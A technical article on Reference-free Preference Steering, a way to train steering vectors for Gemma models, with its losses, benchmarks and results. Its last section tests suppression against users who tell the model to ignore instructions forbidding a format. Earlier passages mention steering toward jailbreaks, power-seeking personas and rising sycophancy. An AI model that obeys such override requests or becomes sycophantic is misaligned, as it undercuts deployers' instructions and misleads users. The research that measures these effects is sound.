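# Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS): training steering vectors with a preference objective

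## Steering vectors and the AxBench result before RePS (to early 2025)

Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS) is a method for training small edits to a language model's internal activity so that the model's answers include or avoid a chosen concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues at Stanford University introduced it in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (May 2025). RePS is a form of representation steering, a branch of interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside neural networks. Steering changes what the model computes while it runs, without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The more familiar alternatives are prompting, where the user asks for the concept, and fine-tuning, which trains the weights further.

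RePS grew out of AxBench, a benchmark that several of the same researchers published in January 2025. Steering performed far worse than prompting on it, and the researchers suspected that much of the gap came from how people trained the steering interventions.

### How a steering vector works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, 26 of them in Google's Gemma-2-2B and 42 in the larger Gemma-2-9B. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the list. Each one computes something from the current numbers and adds the result back on, which the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) writes roughly as

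$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \text{attention}(x^l) + \text{feed-forward}(\ldots)$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The numbers in it at one layer and one token are that token's activations, which form a vector, $h$. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

Every later layer reads from the same running total, so anything added at layer 20 affects everything after it. A steering vector is such an addition:

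$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha w$$

Here $w$ is a fixed vector, of the same length as $h$, that represents the concept. The steering factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative $\alpha$ steers away from the concept. The usual practice is to make the same addition at every token. Removing the addition restores the original model.

Steering vectors rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that one fixed direction could represent a whole concept. In the 2010s, researchers noticed that directions among word vectors seemed to encode meanings, and in 2016 a group working on image generators extracted "attribute vectors" to change the images. Subramani and colleagues brought steering vectors to language models in 2022.

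There are two main ways to get $w$. The cheaper one needs no training at all. Run the model on texts that contain the concept and on texts that don't, average the activations in each pile, and subtract:

$$w_{\text{DiffMean}} = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

$H^+$ holds the activations from texts with the concept, and $H^-$ holds those from texts without it. DiffMean, short for difference in means, subtracts the mean of $H^-$ from the mean of $H^+$. The resulting direction separates the two sets, but the calculation doesn't take into account how adding that direction to the model's activations affects the text it writes.

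The other way is to train $w$ on its effect. Take an instruction $x$ and an example response $y$ that contains the concept, then adjust $w$ until the edited model finds that response likely:

$$\min_w \; -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p\left(y_i \mid x, y_{<i};\; h \leftarrow h + w\right)$$

The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the edited model gives to the $k$ tokens of the response, each predicted from the tokens before it. A token with probability 1/2 adds 0.69 to the loss and a token with probability 1/1000 adds 6.9, so the loss falls as the response becomes more probable. Gradient descent changes only $w$. This is the language-modelling objective, the same loss that ordinary fine-tuning uses. One weakness is that it uses only responses with the concept, so $w$ can lower the loss through anything that makes those responses more probable, including matching their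 tone and layout.

### AxBench

By late 2024 there were many ways to compute $w$ but no common test to compare them. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced one, in particular to test sparse autoencoders, which were then the most prominent source of steering vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. Another language model then writes a short description of each feature based on the texts that activate it.

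AxBench took its concepts from those descriptions. It has four datasets of 500 concepts each, for layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. The concepts vary widely and include "references to rental services and associated equipment", C++ syntax, and mathematical uses of the word "root". Each concept has 144 training examples. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the half that contain the concept, and the Gemma model itself wrote the half that don't. The cost was about $0.008 per concept.

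In the steering test, the edited model answers ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a public collection of everyday requests. Most of these are unrelated to the concept, so the model has to answer the request while also bringing in the concept, such as rental equipment. Each instruction is tested at 14 steering factors. Five of the ten instructions are used to pick the best factor for that concept, and the reported score comes from the other five. Without this split, a method could score well just because it had 14 chances.

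The same gpt-4o-mini acts as judge. It gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction, and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{relevance}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets an overall score of $3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5$. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't get a high score by repeating the concept word forever or by ignoring the concept and answering well.

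In one of the paper's examples, the model has to explain natural selection while expressing the concept "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". The model steered with a sparse-autoencoder vector began with "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and went on to praise the participants. The judge gave it 1 for concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, a harmonic mean of 1.2. A prompted model compared evolution to a sculptor at work and scored 1, 2 and 2, a harmonic mean of 1.5.

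These are the mean scores at layer 20 of each model:

| Method | What it does | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | asks for the concept in words | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | trained low-rank edit to activations at chosen prompt tokens | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| ReFT-r1 | trained vector that also detects the concept | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| LoRA | trained low-rank change to the weights | 0.641 | 0.602 |
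| DiffMean | difference of average activations | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder | feature direction from the dictionary | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Plain trained vector | language-modelling objective alone | 0.001 | 0.024 |

A single answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so with a mean of 0.191, at least four in five answers must have scored zero. For DiffMean, at least two in three must have scored zero.

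Prompting's advantage also grew with model size. LoReFT matched prompting on the 2B model but was far behind on the 9B model. This is partly expected, because developers train these models to follow instructions and a better model follows them better. The prompts were also good. For each concept, gpt-4o-mini wrote a custom prompt telling the model to include the concept even where it seemed out of place.

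The vector in the bottom row did far worse than averaging, which is surprising because it was trained directly on the model's output. Wu, Arora and colleagues chose the training settings for their vectors by how well they detected concepts in text, a separate task in the benchmark, and that may have hurt steering. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, uses the same loss plus a detection component. Its score of 0.630 at layer 20 shows that a single trained direction can steer fairly well there, but the score fell to 0.401 at layer 31. Raising the steering factor didn't solve the problem, because it made answers less relevant for every method.

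Two later papers reported higher steering scores for sparse autoencoders than AxBench had. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, kept only the features shown to change the model's next-token probabilities and scored 0.546 at layer 20 of the 9B model, though this average covers only the features that passed the filter. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features using the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts and came close to AxBench's LoRA score, but remained below prompting. Before any filtering, Arad and colleagues got 0.293 where AxBench reported 0.191. They attributed the difference to a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge, so small gaps between papers deserve little weight.

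### Training on preferences: DPO and BiPO

Everything AxBench trained for steering, it trained on the language-modelling objective or something built around it. Chat models themselves go through a further stage that uses comparisons: here are two answers to one question, and this one is better. The older recipe first fits a separate reward model to such comparisons and then runs reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss can do the job. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) minimises

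$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training (the reference model), and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each fraction measures how much likelier a response has become since training began. The loss falls when the preferred response gains on the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference.

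Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, applied this to steering vectors. They criticized vectors computed by averaging. A common method appended the answer "A" or "B" to multiple-choice questions and subtracted the activations, but the activations at the answer letter could fail to represent what the model was about to write. In one example, a question offered the chance to secretly keep a buried fortune. The researchers appended the greedy answer and added the "wealth-seeking" vector, yet the model continued with a lecture about integrity.

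Their alternative, Bi-directional Preference Optimization (BiPO), trains $w$ on pairs of full responses. Write $y^c$ for the response that shows the target behaviour and $y$ for its opposite. Then BiPO solves

$$\min_w \; -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(d\beta \log\frac{p(y^c \mid x;\, h + dw)}{p(y^c \mid x)} - d\beta \log\frac{p(y \mid x;\, h + dw)}{p(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each training step sets $d$ to $+1$ or $-1$ at random, with equal probability. When $d = +1$, this is DPO with a vector in place of new weights: training adds $w$ and aims to make $y^c$ more likely relative to $y$. When $d = -1$, training subtracts $w$, and the minus sign in front of both terms swaps the preferred and rejected responses, so the aim is to make $y$ more likely relative to $y^c$. The same vector is therefore trained to steer in both directions. The reference model needs no extra storage, because it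 is the same model without the vector. Cao and colleagues reported good results on personas such as power-seeking, on truthfulness, and on both causing and resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training).

Dividing by the reference model's probabilities makes a pair's influence on $w$ shrink as the gain since the start of training grows. It does not change the direction in which the pair moves the vector, because the denominators do not depend on $w$. Suppose the unedited model puts the log-probability of $y^c$ 60 units below that of $y$, as it might for an answer about Python that keeps mentioning a bridge. With $\beta = 0.1$, once the vector has closed 30 of those units, the pair's influence has dropped by about nine tenths, even though $y^c$ is still 30 units below $y$. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspected that this dependence on the reference model limits BiPO when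 the steering is drastic, and RePS weakens that dependence.

In *Steering Gemini with BiDPO*, Turner, Kurzeja and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind also tested BiPO, under the name BiDPO, on a large commercial model, Gemini 1.5. They trained vectors on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy by 16 percentage points. Putting the same 256 questions into the prompt as worked examples raised it by only 4 points, and LoRA raised it by about 18. After Google updated the model, the vector still raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but the worked examples and LoRA both reached 95%. The team stopped the project and called the result largely negative.

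They also found, on inspecting TruthfulQA, that it was a poor dataset. The vector may have learned only surface patterns in the dataset's answer options. Plain DPO, without the coin flip, worked about as well as BiPO.

Wu, Yu and colleagues later cited this trial as evidence that BiPO is less effective on production-sized models. The free-form results fit that reading, because the vector made answers slightly worse on the updated Gemini. The multiple-choice results fit it less well. The vector still produced a similar gain, but prompting overtook it, much as it had between the 2B and 9B models on AxBench.

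## The RePS training objective (May 2025)

Wu and colleagues argued that BiPO's comparison with the unedited reference model works against the goal of steering, because people steer a model to get answers it would otherwise almost never write. RePS trains in two directions, as BiPO does, but removes the reference model from the comparison.

### Scoring responses without a reference model

RePS takes its scoring rule from Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), a method for fine-tuning whole models. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) developed SimPO to address a mismatch in DPO, which rewards a response for how much its probability has grown since training began, even though the model generates text using only its current probabilities. A preferred response can therefore become much more likely during training and still be less likely than the rejected one. After DPO training, the preferred response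 had the higher average log-probability in only about half of their training pairs.

SimPO scores a response by that average instead. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log p_\theta(y^- \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. The constant $\beta$, which worked best between 2.0 and 2.5, scales both scores. The margin $\gamma$ is the lead that the preferred response should have over the rejected one.

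Dividing by length matters because every token adds a negative log-probability to the total. At an average of −1 per token, an 80-token response totals −80 and a 60-token response totals −60, so the longer one scores lower only because it is longer. If the longer response is the preferred one, training has to inflate its probability to make up the difference. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, their models wrote longer and worse text.

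Without a reference model, nothing in the loss stops the trained model from drifting. Meng and colleagues relied on a small learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of large models to limit this. RePS has less of this protection because it trains on a few dozen pairs about a single concept, with a learning rate of 0.04 or 0.08. But it doesn't change the model's weights, and a user can always lower the steering factor.

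### The training pairs

AxBench's training examples don't form pairs, because the responses with and without the concept answer different instructions. Wu and colleagues kept the 72 responses with the concept and added a plain answer to each of their instructions. In their released code, the command that makes these pairs loads Gemma-2-2B, so the plain answers apparently come from the model that the vector will steer.

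In one pair, the instruction is to list some minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, the novels behind *Game of Thrones*, and the concept is "terms related to online gambling and casinos". The preferred response compares House Tarly to a solid table-game strategy and describes House Tyrell as "blooming like chips on a roulette table". The rejected response is a plain list of ten houses.

The rejected response is arguably the better answer to the instruction, since the gambling version names only four houses. Bao, Li and colleagues noted in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) that AxBench's training data represents only the concept, not the trade-off between the concept and the instruction, which the steering score measures. A vector trained on these pairs therefore learns to bring in the concept, and researchers must then search for a steering factor that balances the concept with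 the instruction.

For the larger Gemma-3 models, Wu and colleagues drew every training instruction from the general text pool. AxBench normally picks instructions by the type of concept, so a vector for a mathematical concept is trained on school maths problems but tested on steering answers to everyday requests. Wu and colleagues suspected that this mismatch lowered the scores of trained methods.

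### The positive half of the loss

RePS adds up two losses for each pair. In the positive half, training adds the vector and favours the response with the concept, $y^c$, over the plain response, $y$:

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y^c|}\log p(y^c \mid x;\, h + \alpha w) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y \mid x;\, h + \alpha w)$$

Both terms are SimPO's average log-probabilities, computed with the vector in place. The weight on the first term is

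$$\beta^+ = \max\big(\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y^c \mid x),\; 1\big)$$

These two probabilities come from the model without the vector. RePS is therefore not quite "reference-free", because training still needs that model to set the weight. The weight $\beta^+$ doesn't depend on $w$, so it stays fixed throughout training. A pair that starts with a gap of 60 units between the two responses keeps a weight of 60, whereas in BiPO a pair's influence fades as the vector closes the gap.

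SimPO multiplies the average log-probabilities of both responses by the same constant and subtracts a margin, while RePS weights only the preferred response and has no margin. RePS computes this weight, $\beta^+$, from total log-probabilities rather than averages, so it depends on response length. If both responses were twice as long with the same average log-probabilities, $\beta^+$ would double.

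### The negative half and the null intervention

In the negative half, the plain response is the preferred one:

$$\Delta^- = \frac{\beta^-}{|y|}\log p(y \mid x;\, \Phi_{\text{Null}}) - \frac{1}{|y^c|}\log p(y^c \mid x;\, \Phi_{\text{Null}})$$

$$\beta^- = \max\big(\log p(y^c \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x),\; 1\big)$$

The unedited model almost always gives the plain response the higher probability. The difference inside $\beta^-$ is then negative and the weight is 1. Wu and colleagues call this "a maximal value of 1" in their appendix, but 1 is the lowest value the formula allows.

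$\Phi_{\text{Null}}$ is the null intervention. BiPO subtracts the vector in its negative direction, whereas RePS removes whatever part of the activations already points along it:

$$\Phi_{\text{Null}}(h) = h - \frac{\text{ReLU}(h \cdot w)}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Wu and colleagues adapted the idea from Dominic Widdows's 2003 work on expressing "not" in document search.

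For example, let $w = (3, 4)$ and $h = (2, 1)$. Then $h \cdot w = 10$ and $\|w\|^2 = 25$, so the intervention subtracts $0.4w = (1.2, 1.6)$ from $h$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. The dot product of this result with $w$ is $2.4 - 2.4 = 0$, so no component of $h$ remains along the concept's direction. If $h$ were $(-2, 1)$, its dot product with $w$ would be $-2$, and the intervention would leave $h$ unchanged. Doubling the length of $w$ would not change either result, since only its direction matters here.

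To suppress a concept with the finished vector, Wu and colleagues add the vector with a negative steering factor instead of applying the null intervention it was trained with. With a factor of −1, the same $h$ becomes $(-1, -3)$, whose product with $w$ is −15. The null intervention lowers this product no further than zero, but a negative factor subtracts the same amount from every token, whether or not the concept is present, and can push the product well below zero.

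The full loss adds the two halves, averaged over the training pairs:

$$\min_w \; -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta^+) + \log \sigma(\Delta^-)\right]$$

### A worked example

Suppose that a pair has these log-probabilities, which are made up but plausible:

| Response | Tokens | Unedited total | Unedited average | Average with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60 | −60 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
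| Steered | 80 | −240 | −3.0 | −2.0 |

The vector has already done much of its work, since the steered response has gained and the plain one has lost. The weight is $\beta^+ = -60 - (-240) = 180$, and the positive difference is

$$\Delta^+ = 180 \times (-2.0) - (-1.5) = -358.5$$

When $\Delta^+$ is this far below zero, $-\log \sigma(\Delta^+)$ is almost exactly $-\Delta^+$, so the loss is 358.5. Raising the average log-probability of the steered response by 0.1 would reduce the loss by 18, while lowering that of the plain response by 0.1 would reduce it by only 0.1.

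The printed formula implies that the positive half acts much like a heavily weighted language-modelling loss, though Wu and colleagues don't describe it this way. It makes the steered response more probable, and the plain response has almost no effect. For $\Delta^+$ to rise above zero, the steered response would need an average log-probability above about −0.008, or more than 99% probability per token, which a single vector is very unlikely to reach on ordinary prose. In SimPO, with $\beta = 2$ on both sides and no margin, the same averages give a difference of −1. Once the steered response led by 1.5 in average log-probability per token, the pair would lose about 95% of its influence in SimPO, whereas in RePS it keeps its full influence.

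The factor of 180 has less effect than its size suggests. RePS uses the AdamW optimiser, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant changes little. The relative weights still matter, because the steered response counts 180 times as much as the plain one in this pair, and pairs with a large gap count for more than pairs with a small one.

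The negative half contributes little to the total loss. If the null intervention leaves both responses near their unedited averages, then $\Delta^- = -1.0 + 3.0 = 2.0$ and its loss is about 0.13.

Bao and colleagues print the same formula in their own paper, with the weights in the same place, so a misprint seems unlikely. On their NeurIPS 2025 poster, Wu and colleagues describe the two halves only in words. This reading depends on the training code computing $\beta^+$ from totals, as in the formula. With averages, the weight in this example would be 2 and $\Delta^+$ would be −2.5, and the comparison between the two responses would matter much more. Wu and colleagues found that RePS and the language-modelling objective produce vectors that point in similar directions for the same concept, which fits the reading from totals.

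### Factor sampling

During training, RePS draws the steering factor $\alpha$ in the formulas above at random from a fixed list. The list runs from 2 to 20 in steps of 2 for the Gemma-2 models, and from 20 to 200 in steps of 20 for the Gemma-3 models. In testing, Wu and colleagues try the same factors and four larger ones, up to 50 for Gemma-2 and 400 for Gemma-3.

The reason is that a steering vector only has an effect if it is large enough compared with the activations it is added to, and in these models the activations are large. With a fixed factor of 1, the vector has to grow to the right length during training, and how much it grows depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. With factors of 2 to 20, a much shorter vector is enough. The learned vectors had lengths of roughly 20 to 30, so the scaled vectors had lengths of about 40 to 600. Wu and colleagues chose the factors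 so that the scaled vectors would roughly match the activations in size. Sampling the factor also means that the vector has to work at several strengths, which suits a test that uses 14 strengths.

In Wu and colleagues' tuning runs, steering scores varied far more between settings without factor sampling than with it. Bao and colleagues compiled a more striking comparison. Under the language-modelling objective, vectors trained with a fixed factor of 1 scored 0.072 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.024 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, while vectors trained with sampled factors scored 0.663 and 0.788. The lack of sampling explains much of why the plain trained vector did so badly on AxBench, but sampling doesn't account for all of the improvement, because Wu and colleagues also tuned their vectors for steering instead of concept detection.

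Wu and colleagues gave the language-modelling objective the same factor sampling as RePS to keep that comparison fair. They trained BiPO at a fixed factor of 1 and tested it with its own list of factors. They chose these factors to get the best performance from BiPO, but a fixed factor of 1 worked so badly for the language-modelling objective that it may have hurt BiPO too.

### The LoRA and LoReFT versions

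The loss only needs an intervention with an adjustable strength, so it isn't limited to steering vectors. Wu and colleagues also used it to train LoRA and LoReFT, each at four layers of the model. LoRA adds a second, smaller path next to one of the model's weight matrices $W$:

$$x W + \alpha\, x\, w_1 w_2^{\top}$$

Here $x$ is the input to that matrix, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are matrices with four columns each. If the factor is fixed, one can merge the product into $W$, so the edit adds no overhead when the model runs.

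LoReFT edits the activations directly:

$$h + \alpha\,(h w_1 + b - h w_2)\, w_2^{\top}$$

The four columns of $w_2$ define four directions in the activations. At $\alpha = 1$, LoReFT replaces the values of $h$ along those directions with $h w_1 + b$. It does this only at the first five and last five tokens of the prompt, whereas the steering vector acts on every token, including generated tokens.

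In both methods, the size and direction of the edit depend on the input, so there is no single direction for a null intervention to remove, and the negative half uses negative factors. The factors are smaller, from 0.2 to 2.0 in training, because these edits already scale with the activations.

### Cost and rejected variants

Training one concept takes 5 to 8 minutes on a data-centre or workstation GPU. At that rate, one of AxBench's 500-concept sets takes about 42 to 67 GPU-hours, and the concepts can be trained in parallel.

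Finding good settings took much more computation. Wu and colleagues did around 1,000 tuning runs, with the same number for each objective on a given model and type of intervention. After tuning, they used 18 passes through the data in batches of 6, or 216 updates, for RePS vectors on Gemma-2. For the language-modelling objective, they used 36 updates on the 2B model and 72 on the 9B model.

They tuned on only three concepts to make so many runs feasible. They chose these by training RePS vectors for ten random concepts and keeping the three whose scores best tracked the average. This could bias the settings slightly towards RePS.

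Wu and colleagues used the same three concepts to choose which design ideas to keep. They dropped the idea of adding pairs to the negative half in which the instruction asks for the concept and the preferred response leaves it out, though such pairs seem a natural way to train suppression. Leaving the end-of-text marker out of the training responses produced high steering scores, but they suspected that the judge was simply scoring longer answers higher.

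They also tried to make the steering more selective, since adding the same vector at every token can hurt fluency and relevance. They trained a small extra layer to choose the factor for each token, switched the vector off after a set number of steps, and applied it only when a detector found too little of the concept. Separately, they used another language model to analyze the failures and write new training examples. All of these methods brought negligible gains, and some slowed training or inference.

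Training without the negative half also did worse in these comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with how little weight that half has in the printed formula. Wu and colleagues give no scores for this variant, so the difference may have been small, and they evaluated it on three concepts with a somewhat noisy judge. Bao and colleagues later trained with the positive half alone, while learning the steering factor along with the vector, and got steering scores close to those of the full RePS objective.

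## First results: promoting and suppressing concepts (May 2025)

Wu and colleagues tested RePS on four of Google's Gemma chat models: Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the two AxBench uses, and the newer Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B. They first measured how well the trained interventions bring a concept into the models' answers. They then reversed the sign of the steering factor to test whether the same vectors could keep a concept out, even when a user insists on it.

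### Promoting a concept

The Gemma-2 experiments used AxBench's full sets of 500 concepts per layer. Because computing power was limited, the Gemma-3 experiments used only 100 concepts, all from the set for layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B. Each objective got 72 tuning runs per type of intervention on Gemma-2 and 168 on Gemma-3.

These are the steering scores for vectors, with prompting for comparison:

| Model and layer | Prompting | BiPO | Language-modelling objective | RePS |
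|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.173 | 0.568 | 0.606 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.179 | 0.580 | 0.624 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | not run | 1.219 | 1.230 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | not run | 1.228 | 1.269 |

RePS beats the language-modelling objective in every row, by 7% to 14% on Gemma-2 but by only 1% and 3% on Gemma-3. It beats prompting only in the top row.

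Each Gemma-3 average covers 500 answers, five for each of 100 concepts. The gain of 0.011 on the 12B model would result if four of those answers went from a score of 0 to 1.5. At layer 20 of the 9B model, the average covers 2,500 answers, and the gain of 0.104 would take more than 170 such changes.

Wu and colleagues ran every experiment with a single random seed and reported no error bars. As a check, they repeated two configurations three times each, and the best steering scores differed by at most 0.05. These runs used their development set of only three concepts, so averages over hundreds of concepts should vary less. So the Gemma-2 gains are probably real, but the 12B gain could easily be noise.

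They suggested that the margins were smaller on Gemma-3 because the longer hyperparameter search there helped every method. If so, part of the gain on Gemma-2 may have come from tuning the language-modelling objective too little.

At layer 20 of the 9B model, RePS closes about a third of the gap between the language-modelling vector and prompting. It closes 4% of the gap on the 12B model and 13% on the 27B model. RePS improves more on ReFT-r1, AxBench's best single-direction method, scoring 0.892 against 0.630 at layer 20 of the 9B model. But more than half of that improvement came from the new tuning and factor sampling, which the language-modelling vector also had, rather than from the preference objective.

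As the models grew, the RePS vectors' scores stayed at about the same percentage of the prompting score, with 83% at layer 20 of the 9B model, 83% on the 12B model and 82% on the 27B model. The raw scores are harder to compare across the two families, because answers were limited to 128 tokens for Gemma-2 and 768 for Gemma-3. In a preliminary test, scores rose with length for almost every model, and Wu and colleagues chose 768 because prompting scored highest on average at that length.

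The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of objective. RePS vectors scored 0.892 at layer 20 of the 9B model and 0.624 at layer 31. Each layer has its own list of concepts, but prompting scored almost the same on both lists, so harder concepts are unlikely to explain the drop.

The results for the larger interventions were less uniform. RePS improved LoRA in all six settings, and on the 2B model it raised LoRA's scores above prompting, to 0.798 and 0.793. With LoReFT, RePS scored lower than the language-modelling objective on the layer-10 concepts of the 2B model (0.758 against 0.768) and on the 12B model (0.651 against 0.714). These two results contradict Wu and colleagues' statement that RePS improves performance consistently across all three types of intervention. LoReFT with the language-modelling objective also beat prompting on the 2B model, scoring 0.768 and 0.790.

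On Gemma-3, the simplest intervention, the steering vector, worked best. With RePS on the 27B model, it scored 1.269, compared with 0.982 for LoRA and 0.436 for LoReFT. Wu and colleagues thought a more exhaustive search might raise the LoRA and LoReFT scores, but they didn't attempt one for LoReFT on the 27B model because it would have taken an impractical number of runs.

RePS and language-modelling vectors also seem to break down differently when the steering factor is too high. Wu and colleagues asked a model about drying herbs while steering it towards enjoyable experiences at a factor of 40. With the RePS vector, the model produced rambling but recognisable phrases about joyous gatherings, while with the language-modelling vector it produced mostly commas and scattered words. They reported the same pattern across all concepts and took this as a sign that RePS learns directions for whole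 sequences instead of single words. However, the judge's fluency scores followed similar trends for both objectives, so the difference hardly shows up in AxBench results. Language-modelling vectors were better than RePS vectors at detecting whether a concept is present in a text.

### Was the comparison with BiPO fair?

BiPO came last in every test where Wu and colleagues included it. It scored about 0.2 or less with vectors and LoRA, and below 0.1 with LoReFT. They left it out of the Gemma-3 tests because it had done poorly on the smaller models, so their conclusion that RePS beats BiPO across four model sizes is based on results from only two.

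A bigger problem is that BiPO was trained without the sampled factors that its two competitors had. With a fixed factor, language-modelling vectors scored below 0.1 at layer 10 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, where BiPO scored about 0.2. BiPO is therefore ahead when neither method samples its factors, though only BiPO was tuned for steering. Without a BiPO run that samples its factors, nobody can tell how much of its deficit comes from the reference model and how much from the fixed factor.

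BiPO did much better in a study of AI companionship, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) wanted a chatbot whose warmth they could adjust by degrees. They used BiPO to train vectors for "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as humour, simulated emotion and personal disclosures, in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice the size of the largest Gemma model in the RePS tests.

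The researchers tried vectors at several layers and chose one at layer 31. In a calibration study with 297 people, ratings of the chatbot's relationship-seeking rose steadily as the steering factor increased from −1 to +1, while its coherence showed no significant trend. Over the same range, results on most of 12 standard benchmarks stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's. They then used the vector in trials with 3,534 participants.

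BiPO can therefore work on a large model, but this result doesn't rule out Wu and colleagues' narrower suspicion that it fails when the steering is drastic. Getting a chat model to write a warm reply is a much smaller change than getting it to describe the noble houses of Westeros in casino terms, which it would almost never do unsteered. Kirk and colleagues also had 15,896 training examples for their one behaviour, while the RePS tests used 72 pairs per concept.

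Their checks also showed a side effect. The model's score for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, rose from 36.9% at a factor of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. AxBench doesn't test for such side effects, so RePS vectors could have them too.

### Suppressing a concept

To test suppression, Wu and colleagues had another language model rewrite the AlpacaEval instructions so that each one asked for the concept. They then applied the vector from the promotion tests with a negative factor to try to keep the concept out of the answers. The suppression score uses 2 minus the judge's concept score, so an answer without the concept gets the full 2 points on that part.

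The competing method was a system prompt, a standing instruction that a model's deployer adds to the user's message. For each concept, gpt-4o-mini wrote a system prompt that told the model to avoid the concept, even if that meant not answering the question directly.

| Model and layer | Prompting | Language-modelling objective | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 1.397 | 1.211 | 1.205 |
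| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 1.396 | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.447 | 1.154 | 1.100 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.431 | 0.862 | 0.834 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.297 | 0.912 | 1.035 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.258 | 0.940 | 1.031 |

Prompting scores best in every row. RePS vectors are slightly behind the other vectors on Gemma-2 and clearly ahead on Gemma-3. The 12B result is odd because RePS leads by 0.123 in suppression, although the two objectives were almost level in promotion. The negative half of the RePS loss might explain this lead, but it brought no advantage on Gemma-2, and Wu and colleagues published no suppression scores for vectors trained without it.

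The table has no row for a model with no defence, which makes the 2B scores hard to interpret. The 2B model often failed to bring in a concept even with a good prompt, so some of its suppression score may come from that weakness.

### When users try to override the instruction

A user can contradict a system prompt by adding more text, but a steering vector acts on the activations whatever the user writes. To test whether this makes suppression harder to override, Wu and colleagues wrote 20 rules about the form of an answer, such as replying only in Spanish, adding at least four hashtags or using only capital letters. They modelled the rules on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. They trained a vector to promote each rule, then used it with a negative factor to suppress the behaviour. Short programs checked whether the behaviour was present, and a language model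 still judged relevance and fluency.

In the first kind of attack, the user asks for the forbidden format and tells the model to ignore instructions against it. The researchers had already chosen the steering factors in a test without the attack, so they didn't tune the vectors against it. The next table gives the suppression score without and with the attack. The system prompt here comes before the user's message.

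| Model and layer | System prompt | Language-modelling objective | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.843 → 0.774 | 1.083 → 0.750 | 1.039 → 0.808 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.843 → 0.774 | 1.005 → 0.428 | 0.983 → 0.557 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.924 → 0.561 | 1.198 → 0.873 | 1.124 → 0.952 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.924 → 0.561 | 1.030 → 0.542 | 0.960 → 0.518 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 0.769 → 0.427 | 1.041 → 0.728 | 1.104 → 0.870 |
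| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 0.774 → 0.275 | 0.969 → 0.700 | 0.960 → 0.734 |

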